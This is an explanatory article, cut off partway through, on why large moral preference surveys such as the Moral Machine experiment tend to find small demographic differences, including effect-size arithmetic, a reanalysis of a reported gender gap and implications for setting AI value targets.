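# Why large moral preference surveys often find weak group differences, and what that means for AI values

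## What is a group difference in moral judgment, and when is it weak?

In a moral preference survey, researchers ask large numbers of people moral questions, now mostly online, and record each person's answers along with traits such as age, gender, education, income, religion and politics. Psychologists run these surveys to learn how moral judgment works and how much it varies between groups of people. Companies that build AI systems have recently begun running similar surveys because they have to decide how their systems should behave and want to know what the public thinks.

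Many of these studies find that demographic traits make little difference to the answers. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) gave trolley problems to about 5,000 visitors to a Harvard website. In these stories, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that harms one. The study found "little variation" by gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, reached a similar conclusion from a much larger online study of how self-driving cars should choose between victims. Yet in one of the stories that Hauser and colleagues used, 61% of the women and 49% of the men judged the act permissible. A reader could fairly call that 12-point gap small or substantial, depending mostly on the standard of comparison.

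A group difference is the gap between two demographic groups' average answers to the same moral question. The meaning of "average answer" depends on how the researchers ask the question.

### Ways of asking

The Moral Machine uses forced choice, meaning that players must pick one of two options and can't decline or treat them equally. In one of its dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The player clicks on the outcome they find preferable. Hauser and colleagues instead asked whether an act is morally permissible, yes or no, which lets a respondent permit an act without preferring it. In both studies, a group's average is a percentage.

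With a rating scale, respondents can also show how strongly they judge an act. In *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016) told respondents about Luke, a railway worker who pulls a lever to divert a runaway boxcar away from five repairmen. The boxcar crushes one other repairman instead. Respondents rated Luke's act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Two people who would both have answered "permissible" to a yes-or-no question might choose 4 and 7 on this scale. The group average is then the mean of these ratings.

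In questionnaires, respondents answer questions about general considerations instead of judging a story. They might rate how relevant it is to right and wrong that someone suffered emotionally, or that someone showed a lack of respect for authority, on a scale that goes up to "extremely relevant". Researchers then combine the ratings into scores for broad concerns such as care or loyalty. These scores reflect what people believe matters in their moral judgments, which may not match how they judge a specific case.

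In the newest format, people rate an AI system's answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries converse with chatbots, partly about values and controversial topics. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, asked about 1,000 people to rank four replies to the same prompt and then to rate criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion was that the reply should present arguments on both sides. A rating of a whole reply reflects other things besides moral judgment. Kirk and colleagues' participants commented on style as well as content, so a gap between two groups' ratings could come from either.

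### Three measures of one gap

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups answer a yes-or-no question, and 60% of one group and 50% of the other say yes. The gap between the groups is 10 percentage points. On a rating scale, the gap is the difference between the two groups' mean ratings, in scale points.

The second common measure is the standardised difference, or Cohen's *d*: the gap between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation, which is the typical distance of individual answers from their own group's mean. To apply it to yes-or-no answers, count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. If a share *p* of a group says yes, the standard deviation in that group is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives 0.49 for the first group and 0.50 for the second. Pooled, they come to about 0.495, so

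$$d = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{0.495} \approx 0.20$$

Variance explained is the share of all variation in the answers that group membership accounts for. Across all 200 people the mean is 0.55, and the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45. Each group's mean lies 0.05 away from the overall mean, and the variance between the groups is the square of that distance:

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.55 \times 0.45} = \frac{0.0025}{0.2475} \approx 0.01$$

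Group membership therefore explains about 1% of the variance. The square root of this figure, about 0.10, is the correlation *r* between group and answer.

So in the same data, one group is ten points more likely to say yes, and group membership leaves 99% of the variation unexplained. The relationship between these two measures also varies, as a few other pairs of percentages show.

| Share saying yes in two groups of equal size | Gap | Cohen's *d* | Variance explained |
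|---|---|---|---|
| 52% and 50% | 2 points | 0.04 | 0.04% |
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 0.20 | 1% |
| 61% and 49% (the women and men above) | 12 points | 0.24 | 1.5% |
| 15% and 5% | 10 points | 0.34 | 2.8% |
| 65% and 35% | 30 points | 0.63 | 9% |

Variance explained is the measure most likely to mislead, because it squares the gap. In the bottom row, nearly two thirds of one group say yes and nearly two thirds of the other say no, yet a writer could still report that the trait explains "only 9%" of the variance. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) illustrates this with a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with the payoff is also twice as high (0.89 against 0.45). But the dime explains 80% of the variance and the nickel 20%, which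 makes the dime look four times as important.

*Effect Sizes*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, stresses that Cohen's *d* depends on the spread of answers as well as on the gap between the means. The same gap therefore gives a smaller *d* when the members of each group disagree more among themselves, which matters a good deal for moral questions. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, most people agreed that it was important for a chatbot to be factual, fluent or helpful, and the standard deviations were around 15 points on a 100-point scale. Answers about whether it matters that a chatbot share the user's values varied much more, with a standard deviation of 26. A 5-point gap between two groups would give a *d* of about 0.33 on the first set of questions and 0.19 on the values question.

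Psychologists have long judged whether a difference is weak by the conventions of the statistician Jacob Cohen, who called a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Funder and Ozer consider these labels meaningless without an answer to "compared with what?" or "for what purpose?", and they report that Cohen himself came to regret them. They prefer to compare effects with familiar ones. For example, the correlation between taking an antihistamine and getting relief from a runny nose is about 0.11, roughly as strong as the 60/50 example. They also look at consequences, since a ten-point gap in a group of ten million amounts to a million people. But they caution that small effects are more likely than large ones to be the product of a flaw in the study, so researchers need to estimate them carefully before relying on them.

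Percentage points are probably the best measure to start with when choosing an AI system's values, because they measure shares of people. The other two measures are still useful for comparing studies that used different scales.

### Four meanings of "no difference"

People use the phrase "no difference between groups" for at least four findings, and each supports a different conclusion.

Sometimes "weak" means only that the researchers did not detect a difference, which is a null result. In the 60/50 example, with 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −4 to 24 points. Because the interval includes zero, the researchers would normally report no significant difference. Yet their best estimate is 10 points, and the data fit a true gap of 20 about as well as they fit a gap of zero. Halsey (2025), in *Saying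 'no' with confidence*, reminds biologists that the usual test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. Hauser and colleagues compared men and women on how often a person gave opposite verdicts on two closely matched stories, and got a *p*-value of 0.057, just above the customary cut-off of 0.05. By that convention they were right to report no significant difference, but the result is poor evidence that men and women are the same in this respect.

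A precisely estimated small difference is much stronger evidence of similarity. If 10,000 people in each group answer and the percentages are 52 and 50, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points. A careless headline would announce a difference in this study and none in the study of 200 people, although only the larger study gives good grounds for calling the groups close. *Effect Sizes* describes an extreme case, an experiment on about 310,000 Facebook users. When the experimenters hid some of the cheerful posts in users' feeds, the share of positive words in the users' own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points. The result was highly significant, with a *d* of 0.02. (An equivalence test, which checks whether a gap is smaller than a limit set in advance, puts this kind of reasoning on a formal footing.)

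Groups may also share a preference but differ in its strength. In the Moral Machine, both men and women preferred to spare female characters, but women did so more strongly. Hauser and colleagues use "little variation" in a similar sense. In one of their stories, Ned's case, harming one person is the means of saving five, while in another, Oscar's case, the harm is only a foreseen side effect. Both sexes approved of Oscar's act more often than Ned's, by 68% to 49% among men and 75% to 61% among women. Women's approval was 12 points higher than men's in Ned's case and 7 points higher in Oscar's, but both sexes showed the same pattern, which was mainly what the researchers wanted to test. The size of a gap doesn't show whether two groups have the same majority view. Groups at 90% and 60% have the same majority view despite a gap of 30 points, while groups at 51% and 49% have opposite majorities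 and a gap of 2.

People in the same group can disagree widely even when the difference between groups is weak. Researchers call this within-group disagreement. Hauser and colleagues also asked about Denise, a passenger who turns a runaway train away from five people and towards one. Among Catholics, 88% judged this permissible, compared with 93% of Protestants and 89% of people with no religion. For Ned's act, the figures were 56%, 58% and 53%. The religious groups are within five points of each other in both stories, but nearly everyone agrees about Denise, while each group is split almost evenly about Ned. Within-group disagreement is also high in the 60/50 example, where two people drawn at random from the 60% group will disagree 48% of the time, almost as often as two people drawn from different groups (50%).

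### Why designers of AI systems look at group differences

A value target is the set of principles, preferences or ratings that developers train or instruct an AI system to follow. Designers look at group differences to decide whose answers to collect and whether a single average can represent everyone. The second decision requires particular care if they want a pluralistic target, meaning one that should accommodate people who disagree about values.

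One value target is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training and evaluation. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers had about 1,000 people rank chatbot replies, compared the rankings with the Spec, and changed parts of the Spec as a result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an earlier attempt, in which researchers fine-tuned a language model on principles they had gathered from the public.

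Several explanations could account for weak group differences in moral surveys. People choose whether to take part in most online studies, and those who do may resemble each other more than they resemble the groups they come from. Groups may interpret a question differently, so similar average answers could hide different views. The wording, answer options or choice of topic may leave little room for groups to differ. Some studies have too few respondents from a group to detect a moderate difference (low statistical power). Or the groups may really be alike, with most of the disagreement within them. All five explanations can be partly true, and how much each contributes may vary between surveys.

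## How small are the group differences in the Moral Machine?

A shortage of data can't explain the weak group differences in the Moral Machine, because almost half a million players completed its demographic survey. Awad and colleagues concluded that age, education, gender, income, politics and religion had "no sizable impact" on any of the moral preferences they studied. But one of their supporting figures is probably a hundred times too small. They reported that men are 0.06% less inclined than women to spare female characters, but the real gap is more likely to be about six percentage points.

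### The experiment

Awad and colleagues launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016 and analysed the decisions that visitors made up to December 2017. Each session presents 13 crash dilemmas, and in each one the player must choose which of two groups to spare. Each group has one to five members, drawn from twenty characters including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

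Twelve of the 13 dilemmas test six contrasts, two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or old, fit or large, higher or lower social status, and women or men. The software matches the two sides, as Awad and colleagues describe in the supplement to the article. In a gender dilemma, a female athlete on one side faces a male athlete on the other. In a dilemma about numbers, both sides have the same characters, but one side also has extra ones. The remaining dilemma is completely random.

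In every dilemma the software also varies three other features: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether a group is inside the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. With these, there are nine attributes and about 26 million possible dilemmas. Because the software combines the features at random, researchers can separate their effects. If players spare the young more often than the old, it can't be because the young characters crossed on a green light more often.

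People in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions. After finishing a session, players could fill in a survey on their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views. The analysis of group differences covers the 492,921 people who filled it in.

### What an AMCE measures

Awad and colleagues summarise each preference as an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much a feature, such as being young, changes the probability that players spare a character, averaged over all the other features. For age the AMCE is 0.49, so players are 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

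In a forced choice, the two probabilities add up to 1. If players spare the young in a share *p* of the age dilemmas, they spare the old in the remaining 1 − *p*, and

$$\text{AMCE} = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

An AMCE of 0.49 therefore corresponds to a *p* of about 0.745, which means players spared the younger side in roughly three out of four age dilemmas. The conversion is approximate because the researchers weighted some kinds of dilemma more than others. The preference for letting the car stay on course has an AMCE of only 0.06, which is a 53 to 47 split.

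Under this formula, if two groups' choices differ by 5 percentage points, their AMCEs differ by 10. The difference doubles because the design always sets women against men and the young against the old. Awad and colleagues note that adding dilemmas with similar characters on both sides, such as men against men, could be expected to halve the AMCEs for gender, age, fitness, status and species. Anyone who compares a gap in choices with a gap in AMCEs has to convert one of them first.

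### How the researchers compared groups

"The Moral Machine Experiment" first compared simple pairs of groups. For age, politics and religion, it compared the top quarter of respondents with the bottom quarter. For income, it compared people earning more than $80,000 a year with those earning less than $10,000. For education, it compared people with graduate degrees with those who had a high-school diploma, vocational training or less. For gender, it compared all men with all women.

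Each of the nine AMCEs had the same direction in all twelve groups. For example, conservatives and progressives both preferred to spare the young, and so did older and younger players. Awad and colleagues considered this more important than the size of the differences.

Agreement in direction is stronger evidence of similarity for some preferences than for others. Players spared the young in about 75% of dilemmas, so a group could fall 24 points below that average and still favor the young. Agreement was therefore almost guaranteed unless the groups were very far apart. It is more informative for staying on course, where the overall split was 53 to 47 and a group only 4 points below average would have had the opposite preference. The researchers also split respondents by only one characteristic at a time, so they could have missed a reversal in a narrower group, such as older religious women.

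Simple pairs have another problem, which is that the characteristics overlap. Female respondents were more likely to be young, so a difference between men and women could partly be a difference between ages. To separate them, Awad and colleagues put all six characteristics into one regression for each preference. For sparing women, it has roughly this form:

$$\text{spared women} = a + b_1\,\text{male} + b_2\,\text{age} + b_3\,\text{income} + b_4\,\text{college} + b_5\,\text{politics} + b_6\,\text{religiosity} + \dots$$

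The outcome is 1 if the player spared the women and 0 if the player spared the men. The dots stand for other features of the dilemma and for random error. Each coefficient *b* is an estimate of how much the outcome changes with one characteristic while the others stay fixed. "Male" and "college" are yes-or-no variables, so *b*₁ is the estimated difference between men and women. The researchers standardised the other four, so *b*₂ is the estimated change when age increases by one standard deviation.

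"The Moral Machine experiment" reported that all coefficients for the six characteristics were below 0.1, and that gender and religiosity had the most notable effects. It called the variation between individuals "theoretically important, but not essential information for policymakers".

### Is the gender gap 0.06% or six points?

The published article reports that male respondents are "0.06% less inclined to spare females". Taken literally, this means that if women spared the female characters in 60% of gender dilemmas, men did so in 59.94%. That difference of six decisions in ten thousand would be negligible for almost any purpose. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* also described the gap as small, reporting that both sexes tended to sacrifice men, but men were "slightly less inclined to do so".

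The method in the supplement suggests a much larger difference. In a linear regression on an outcome of 0 or 1, a coefficient is a change in probability, so a coefficient of −0.06 for men means they spared the women 6 percentage points less often. On the AMCE scale, that is a gap of 12 points. The most likely explanation for the article's "0.06%" is that someone copied the coefficient into the text and added a percent sign without multiplying by 100.

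The wording of earlier versions fits this explanation. In a manuscript in MIT's repository, Awad and colleagues wrote that men were "0.06 percentage point" less inclined to spare females, and in the same sentence gave the effect of religiosity on sparing humans as 0.09, with no unit. A later manuscript, in the University of Exeter's repository, also has "percentage point" for gender and no unit for religiosity. Both figures have a percent sign in the journal. The general limit, "all below 0.1", has no unit in any of the three versions. The units seem to have changed during writing and editing while the numbers stayed the same.

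A gap of 0.06 percentage points would also have been too small for the study to detect. Each session includes two gender dilemmas, so 492,921 people who each finished one session would make about 986,000 gender decisions. About 70% of the sample were men, so the standard error of the gap between men and women (its typical sampling error) would be about 0.11 percentage points, nearly twice the supposed effect. Some people played several sessions, but even with twice as many decisions the standard error would be about 0.08 points. On the literal reading, one of the most notable effects the researchers singled out was a difference they couldn't distinguish from zero.

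They also plotted men's and women's AMCEs side by side on an axis from 0 to 0.8 and commented that women had the stronger preference for sparing women. On the literal reading, the two points would be about 0.001 apart, too close for a reader to see a gap, whereas a difference of 0.12 would be obvious.

The six-point figure is still an inference, but Awad and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone could settle the question by rerunning the regression.

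### Is six points small?

The group differences are small by the usual statistical measures. If men and women differ by 6 percentage points on a question that splits people roughly 60 to 40, Cohen's *d* is about 0.12, and gender explains about 0.3% of the variance. Knowing a player's gender would barely help predict a single choice.

The gap between men and women may be large relative to the overall preference for sparing women. Awad and colleagues plot the overall AMCE for this preference but don't print its value. It is one of the weaker preferences, with most countries' values between roughly 0 and 0.3. Suppose the overall figure is 0.15 and 70% of players are men. A 6-point gap in choices then gives an AMCE of about 0.11 for men and 0.23 for women, making the women's preference about twice as strong. The ratio would be nearly 3 if the overall figure were 0.10, and 1.7 if it were 0.20.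 All three cases are compatible with the finding that neither group reversed the preference.

The limit of 0.1 is also more generous than it sounds. If the coefficients are changes in probability, a characteristic could shift choices by almost 10 percentage points, or almost 20 on the AMCE scale, and still stay below the limit. The overall preference for staying on course is only 6 points on that scale. Awad and colleagues describe the preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people as "weaker but clear effects". Calling a preference of 0.15 clear but not counting a difference of 0.12 in it as sizable seems inconsistent, yet on this reading that difference would fall below the limit.

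Standardising makes some characteristics look weaker still. The gender coefficient compares all men with all women, but the age coefficient measures the difference across only one standard deviation of age. The oldest and youngest quarters of a sample are typically at least two standard deviations apart. An age coefficient of 0.04 would therefore look smaller than the gender coefficient of 0.06, but it would mean a gap of at least 8 percentage points between those quarters.

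### Why the countries look further apart

When Awad and colleagues compared countries, however, they found three clusters. They calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped the countries with a method that repeatedly merges the most similar ones. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Surprisingly, as Scientific American noted, Czechs answered like Latin Americans, and Sri Lankans like western Europeans.

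The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of higher status were both weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in Southern countries also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

These patterns are unlikely to be accidents. Players from more individualistic countries more strongly preferred to spare the larger group (a rank correlation of 0.50), and players from more unequal countries more strongly preferred to spare people of higher status (0.41). But a rank correlation measures only how well two orderings match, so it could be perfect even if countries' preferences differed by a fraction of a percentage point.

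To judge the size of the differences, a reader needs them in the original units, but the article's comparison of the three clusters is in *z*-scores. For each preference, Awad and colleagues took a country's AMCE, subtracted the average over all countries and divided by the standard deviation across countries:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

This conversion is sensible before clustering, because otherwise the preferences that vary most would dominate the result. But it also removes all information about the size of the differences between countries. Countries end up with a standard deviation of 1 on every preference, whether the original AMCEs differed by 30 points or by a third of a point.

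The preference for sparing women shows how much using *z*-scores affects the comparison. Country AMCEs for this preference range over roughly 0.3. About a hundred values usually span around five standard deviations, so one standard deviation here is probably close to 0.06. If so, two clusters one unit apart in *z*-scores differ by 0.06 on the AMCE scale, or 3 percentage points in actual choices. The gap of 0.12 between men and women would be two units. If the chart of clusters had also included men and women, gender might have looked like a major moral divide.

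Some of the spread between countries is also noise. A country with 101 respondents might have about 200 gender decisions, which would give its gender AMCE a standard error of around 0.07. The small countries at the extremes may be there partly by chance.

A public website for the project uses a scale that stretches the differences even more. For each preference, it assigns 0 to the country where the preference is weakest and 1 to the country where it is strongest. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, use these scores as a benchmark for language models that decide whom a robot should help first. On sparing more lives, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68. The original AMCEs range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so their gap is probably about 0.14, or 7 percentage points in choices. Japanese players still saved the larger group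 about 70% of the time. As Ng and Kasneci point out, a low score doesn't mean that a country rejects the preference. On the three preferences they study (sparing more lives, the young and people of higher status), all the ranked countries lean the same way and differ only in how strongly.

Awad and colleagues found the same for men and women, and for conservatives and progressives. Yet they set the demographic differences aside as inessential for policymakers, while warning that differences between clusters "may pose greater problems". Countries may deserve more attention for a practical reason, since governments write traffic law for a whole country rather than for one sex or age group, but this is not evidence that the differences between countries are larger.

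### People and countries on one scale

*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim et al., 2025) reanalyzed about 11.2 million survey answers from 463,675 players to calculate how far apart pairs of groups are across all the preferences. A distance of zero would mean that two groups had identical AMCEs.

These distances are hard to interpret by themselves, so the table also converts them into gaps in choices. The conversions treat each distance as a straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared AMCE gaps on the nine preferences. The third column shows the gap if two groups differ equally on all nine preferences, and the fourth shows the gap if they differ on only one.

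| Groups compared | Distance | Gap in choices if spread evenly | Gap in choices if on one preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older and younger | 0.33 | 5.5 points | 16.5 points |
| Women and men | 0.27 | 4.5 points | 13.5 points |
| Western and Eastern countries | 0.17 | 2.8 points | 8.5 points |
| Conservative and progressive | 0.12 | 2.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Less and more educated | 0.10 | 1.7 points | 5.0 points |
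| Less and more religious | 0.08 | 1.3 points | 4.0 points |
| Lower and higher income | 0.07 | 1.2 points | 3.5 points |

People differ more by age and gender than between Western and Eastern countries, the reverse of what the original article would lead readers to expect. They differ less by politics, education, religion and income. Even the smallest distance is well above what sampling error would produce with this many answers, so the groups at the bottom of the table do differ, but only slightly. Kim and colleagues also found that when language models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) were told to answer as members of such groups, their answers differed more between personas than people's answers did between the corresponding groups.

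The gender distance is further evidence that the "0.06%" is a mistake. If all nine gaps between men and women were below 0.1 percentage points in choices, they would be below 0.002 on the AMCE scale. Even simply adding them up would give less than 0.018, nowhere near 0.27. The six-point reading fits much better. In the MIT manuscript, Awad and colleagues listed a second gender effect: men were 0.09 more inclined than women to spare humans over pets. Read as changes in probability, the two effects are AMCE gaps of 0.12 and 0.18, and together they produce a distance of

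$$\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.18^2} \approx 0.22$$

Modest differences on the other seven preferences would bring this up to 0.27.

The case for multiplying by 100 is strong for gender but weak for religion. The article's figure for religiosity is 0.09 per standard deviation, again for sparing humans. If this is also a change in probability, two groups one standard deviation apart would differ by 0.18 on the AMCE scale from that preference alone. But the distance between the religious groups over all preferences is only 0.08. The regression holds the other five characteristics fixed and the distance doesn't, which might explain some of the mismatch but probably not all of it. Perhaps the religiosity figure has a misplaced decimal point, or perhaps it really was a percentage.

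The ranking of age above region also needs some care, because the choice of groups favours age. The older group is 32 to 75 and the younger group is 18 to 21, so the comparison leaves out everyone in their twenties from 22 up. Removing the middle of a distribution widens the gap between the ends. (On the other hand, a 32-year-old is hardly old, and a comparison with people over 65 might have produced a larger gap still.)

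Kim and colleagues pooled many countries into two large groups, weighting each country by its number of responses. Differences between countries in the same pool cancel out, and the countries with the most players dominate. The largest national sample in the Moral Machine has 448,125 people and the smallest in the cluster analysis has 101. The comparison also leaves out the Southern cluster, which had some of the most distinctive preferences.

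Comparing gender with region is fairer because it includes all the men and all the women, with no middle group removed. The gender difference is still larger, at 0.27 against 0.17 for region. But this holds only for the two pools of countries. Individual countries can be much further apart. Two at opposite ends of the range for sparing women would differ by about 0.3 on that preference alone, more than men and women differ on all nine preferences together.

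## Do other large studies of moral and fairness judgment find the same?

Other large studies also mostly find small group differences, at least on unfamiliar dilemmas or broad principles. The differences are larger when a question is about a current political dispute, such as whether an algorithm should favour people whose group has suffered discrimination. Professionals who build or test AI systems also differ from the public, sometimes by more than women differ from men.

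### Trolley problems on the Moral Sense Test

Hauser and colleagues collected answers on a website called the Moral Sense Test between September 2003 and January 2004. Visitors came from 120 countries, but most were from English-speaking ones. Each read three dilemmas and a control story. In the sharpest contrast, 89% of respondents judged it permissible for Denise to turn a runaway train towards one person, while 11% judged it permissible for Frank to shove a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train.

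The researchers then divided respondents by nationality, ethnicity, religion, education, age, gender and exposure to moral philosophy. All 36 groups they tested judged Denise's act permissible significantly more often than Frank's. But the overall gap between the two acts is 78 points, so two groups could differ by 30 points on each act and both still show this pattern.

The answers about Frank alone do vary between groups. Among people in their twenties, 18% permitted the shove, compared with 6% of people in their fifties. Among people with no religion, 16% permitted it, compared with 6% of Catholics. If about half of each group read Frank's story first, as the design implies, these gaps have standard errors of around 3 points, so they are unlikely to be chance. The gender gap was smaller. Among women, 13% permitted the shove. The article prints 90% for men, which must be a misprint for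 9% because the overall figure is 11%.

Age also had opposite effects in different stories. Younger people were more likely than older people to permit the shove, but less likely to permit Ned's act, in which the harm is the means of saving five. Only 48% of people in their twenties judged Ned's act permissible, compared with 61% of people in their sixties. Averaging the two stories would show almost no effect of age.

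Hauser and colleagues directly tested how often one person gave opposite verdicts on paired stories. For Ned and Oscar, they found only tiny group differences. Age, for example, explained 1.4% of the variance. But only 5.8% of people gave opposite verdicts on this pair, which left groups very little room to differ. The rate was presumably so low because the stories are nearly identical and people like to be consistent.

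The first story each person read is more informative, since nobody was yet trying to be consistent. Among people who had studied moral philosophy, 53% permitted Ned's act and 78% permitted Oscar's, a difference of 25 points. Among everyone else the figures were 57% and 70%, a difference of 13. If half of each group read each story, the gap between 25 and 13 is nearly three times its standard error. Hauser and colleagues reported no significant effect of philosophy courses on this distinction, but their own first answers suggest that there may be one. (It is one comparison among many, so it could still be a fluke.)

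The Moral Sense Test later grew to 145 scenarios with much more varied content. Among 8,778 respondents, gender, education, politics and religion sometimes produced significant differences in the expected direction, but the effect sizes were consistently tiny. Because the scenarios were more varied, this is better evidence of similarity than results from four scenarios about trains.

However, Hauser and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar, artificial scenarios over real issues such as abortion, euthanasia or warfare, explaining that respondents would have no personal attachment to the details. That makes sense for studying intuition, but it excludes the topics on which churches and political parties have told their members what to think, where one would most expect religion and politics to matter.

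### The same dilemmas in 42 countries

In 2017 the Moral Machine website added a "Classic" mode with three trolley problems instead of dilemmas about self-driving cars. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the choices of 70,000 people who used this mode in ten languages. It included only countries where at least 200 people had answered all three problems.

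In each problem, an empty boxcar is about to kill five people, and the website asks what "the man in blue" should do. In Switch, he can divert the boxcar to a side track, where it will kill one person. Loop is the same except that the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the boxcar saves them only because the one person's body stops it. In Footbridge, he can push a large person in front of the boxcar.

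In all 42 countries, more people chose the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop, and more in Loop than in Footbridge. The averages across countries were 81%, 72% and 51%. This agreement is more impressive than that of the 36 groups about Denise and Frank, because Switch and Loop are only 9 points apart and a country could easily have reversed them. An earlier project in 19 countries found a significant preference for Switch over Loop in only 11, but samples in the other eight were typically about 60 people per problem or fewer, so the apparent exceptions were probably noise.

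The level of support varied. As samples got larger, countries converged on a similar gap between Switch and Loop, but not between Loop and Footbridge. Awad and colleagues infer that culture strongly influences judgments about pushing someone.

They link part of the variation to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Across 23 countries, higher relational mobility was associated with more support for sacrifice, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. They suggest that people who endorse sacrifice look less trustworthy, which does them more harm where friends are hard to replace. The association remained when they controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. It came mostly from Asian countries, where the correlations reached 0.95, although the reported *p*-values imply that the calculation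 included only six Asian countries.

Differences between East and West depend heavily on which countries represent each. Americans are among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice one person to save five, while Chinese and Japanese respondents are among the least willing in Asia. Many earlier studies compared these countries, so Awad and colleagues think those studies may have overestimated the gap.

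The 40-point difference between the two websites is larger than any of the demographic gaps described above. Volunteers on both sites answered nearly the same question about Footbridge, but only 11% of the Harvard sample said the shove was permissible, while an average of 51% on the other site said the man should push. The wording doesn't obviously explain this, since anyone who thinks he should push must also think pushing is permissible, which ought to make the second figure lower. Awad and colleagues point to the make-up of their sample and to evidence that acceptance has risen over recent decades, reaching about 45 to 60% among people born after 1990.

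### Which facts may an algorithm use?

Most decisions that software makes are unlike trolley problems. Courts in several US jurisdictions, for example, use a tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 329 Americans from the paid survey platform Prolific about a similar tool for bail decisions. Respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that it was fair to use each of eight facts about a defendant, including the current charge, prior offences, juvenile crimes, age, gender and race.

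The average rating rose by 0.24 points with each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative" on a five-level political scale, so the two ends were almost one point apart. Age, gender, race and education had no significant effect on the average across all eight facts.

The null results for gender and education are fairly informative. Men's ratings were 0.05 points higher than other respondents', with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.25. The interval for the difference by degree status was similar. The standard errors imply that individuals' average ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points. A gender gap of more than 0.3 standard deviations is therefore unlikely, whereas very liberal and very conservative respondents differed by about one standard deviation, which is large by Cohen's conventions.

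Some larger gaps appear for single facts. The political extremes were about 1.6 points apart on juvenile misdemeanours. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than people who hadn't, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. Men rated the use of race about a quarter of a point fairer than other respondents did. That last result is shaky, because the researchers tested ten traits against eight facts, and 80 such tests would produce about four false positives at the usual 5% threshold.

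The political groups still ranked the eight facts in almost the same order. All of them considered the current charge and adult criminal record fairer to use than race or gender. As in the Moral Machine, the groups differed mostly in how strong their judgments were.

Earlier research had also found little effect of demographics. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe a study by Albach and Wright, who tested 4,536 possible relationships between demographic traits and fairness ratings in six settings, including loans and child protection. Only 21 were significant. A 5% threshold would have produced about 227 by chance alone, so they must have used a much stricter one, which reduces false positives but makes modest real differences easy to miss.

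Reviews give demographics a larger role. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), younger, more educated and male respondents tend to see automated decisions as fairer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the bail study, since a person can approve of automated decisions in general and still object to particular inputs. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reports that conservatives rate the use of sensitive information, such as race and gender, as fairer than liberals do. In one study it covers, liberals' ratings fell much more than conservatives' when a piece of information increased the disparity between groups.

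Whether men and women differ also depends on the setting. Pierson found that women were less likely than men to want gender included in a system that recommends university courses. In the bail study, men and women rated the use of gender similarly. Women may object more when using gender could steer them away from science courses than when it affects defendants, most of whom are men.

### What the public and AI practitioners want from AI

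Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, compared the public with AI developers. They surveyed 743 Americans chosen to match the census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed inattentive respondents, 516, 607 and 140 remained. The practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter or mailing lists at a large technology company, so they may not be typical of their profession.

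Respondents chose the five most important values for AI from a list of twelve. They then rated the importance of values in four settings (medical diagnosis, bank loans, advertising and film recommendations) and said what developers should do when two values conflict.

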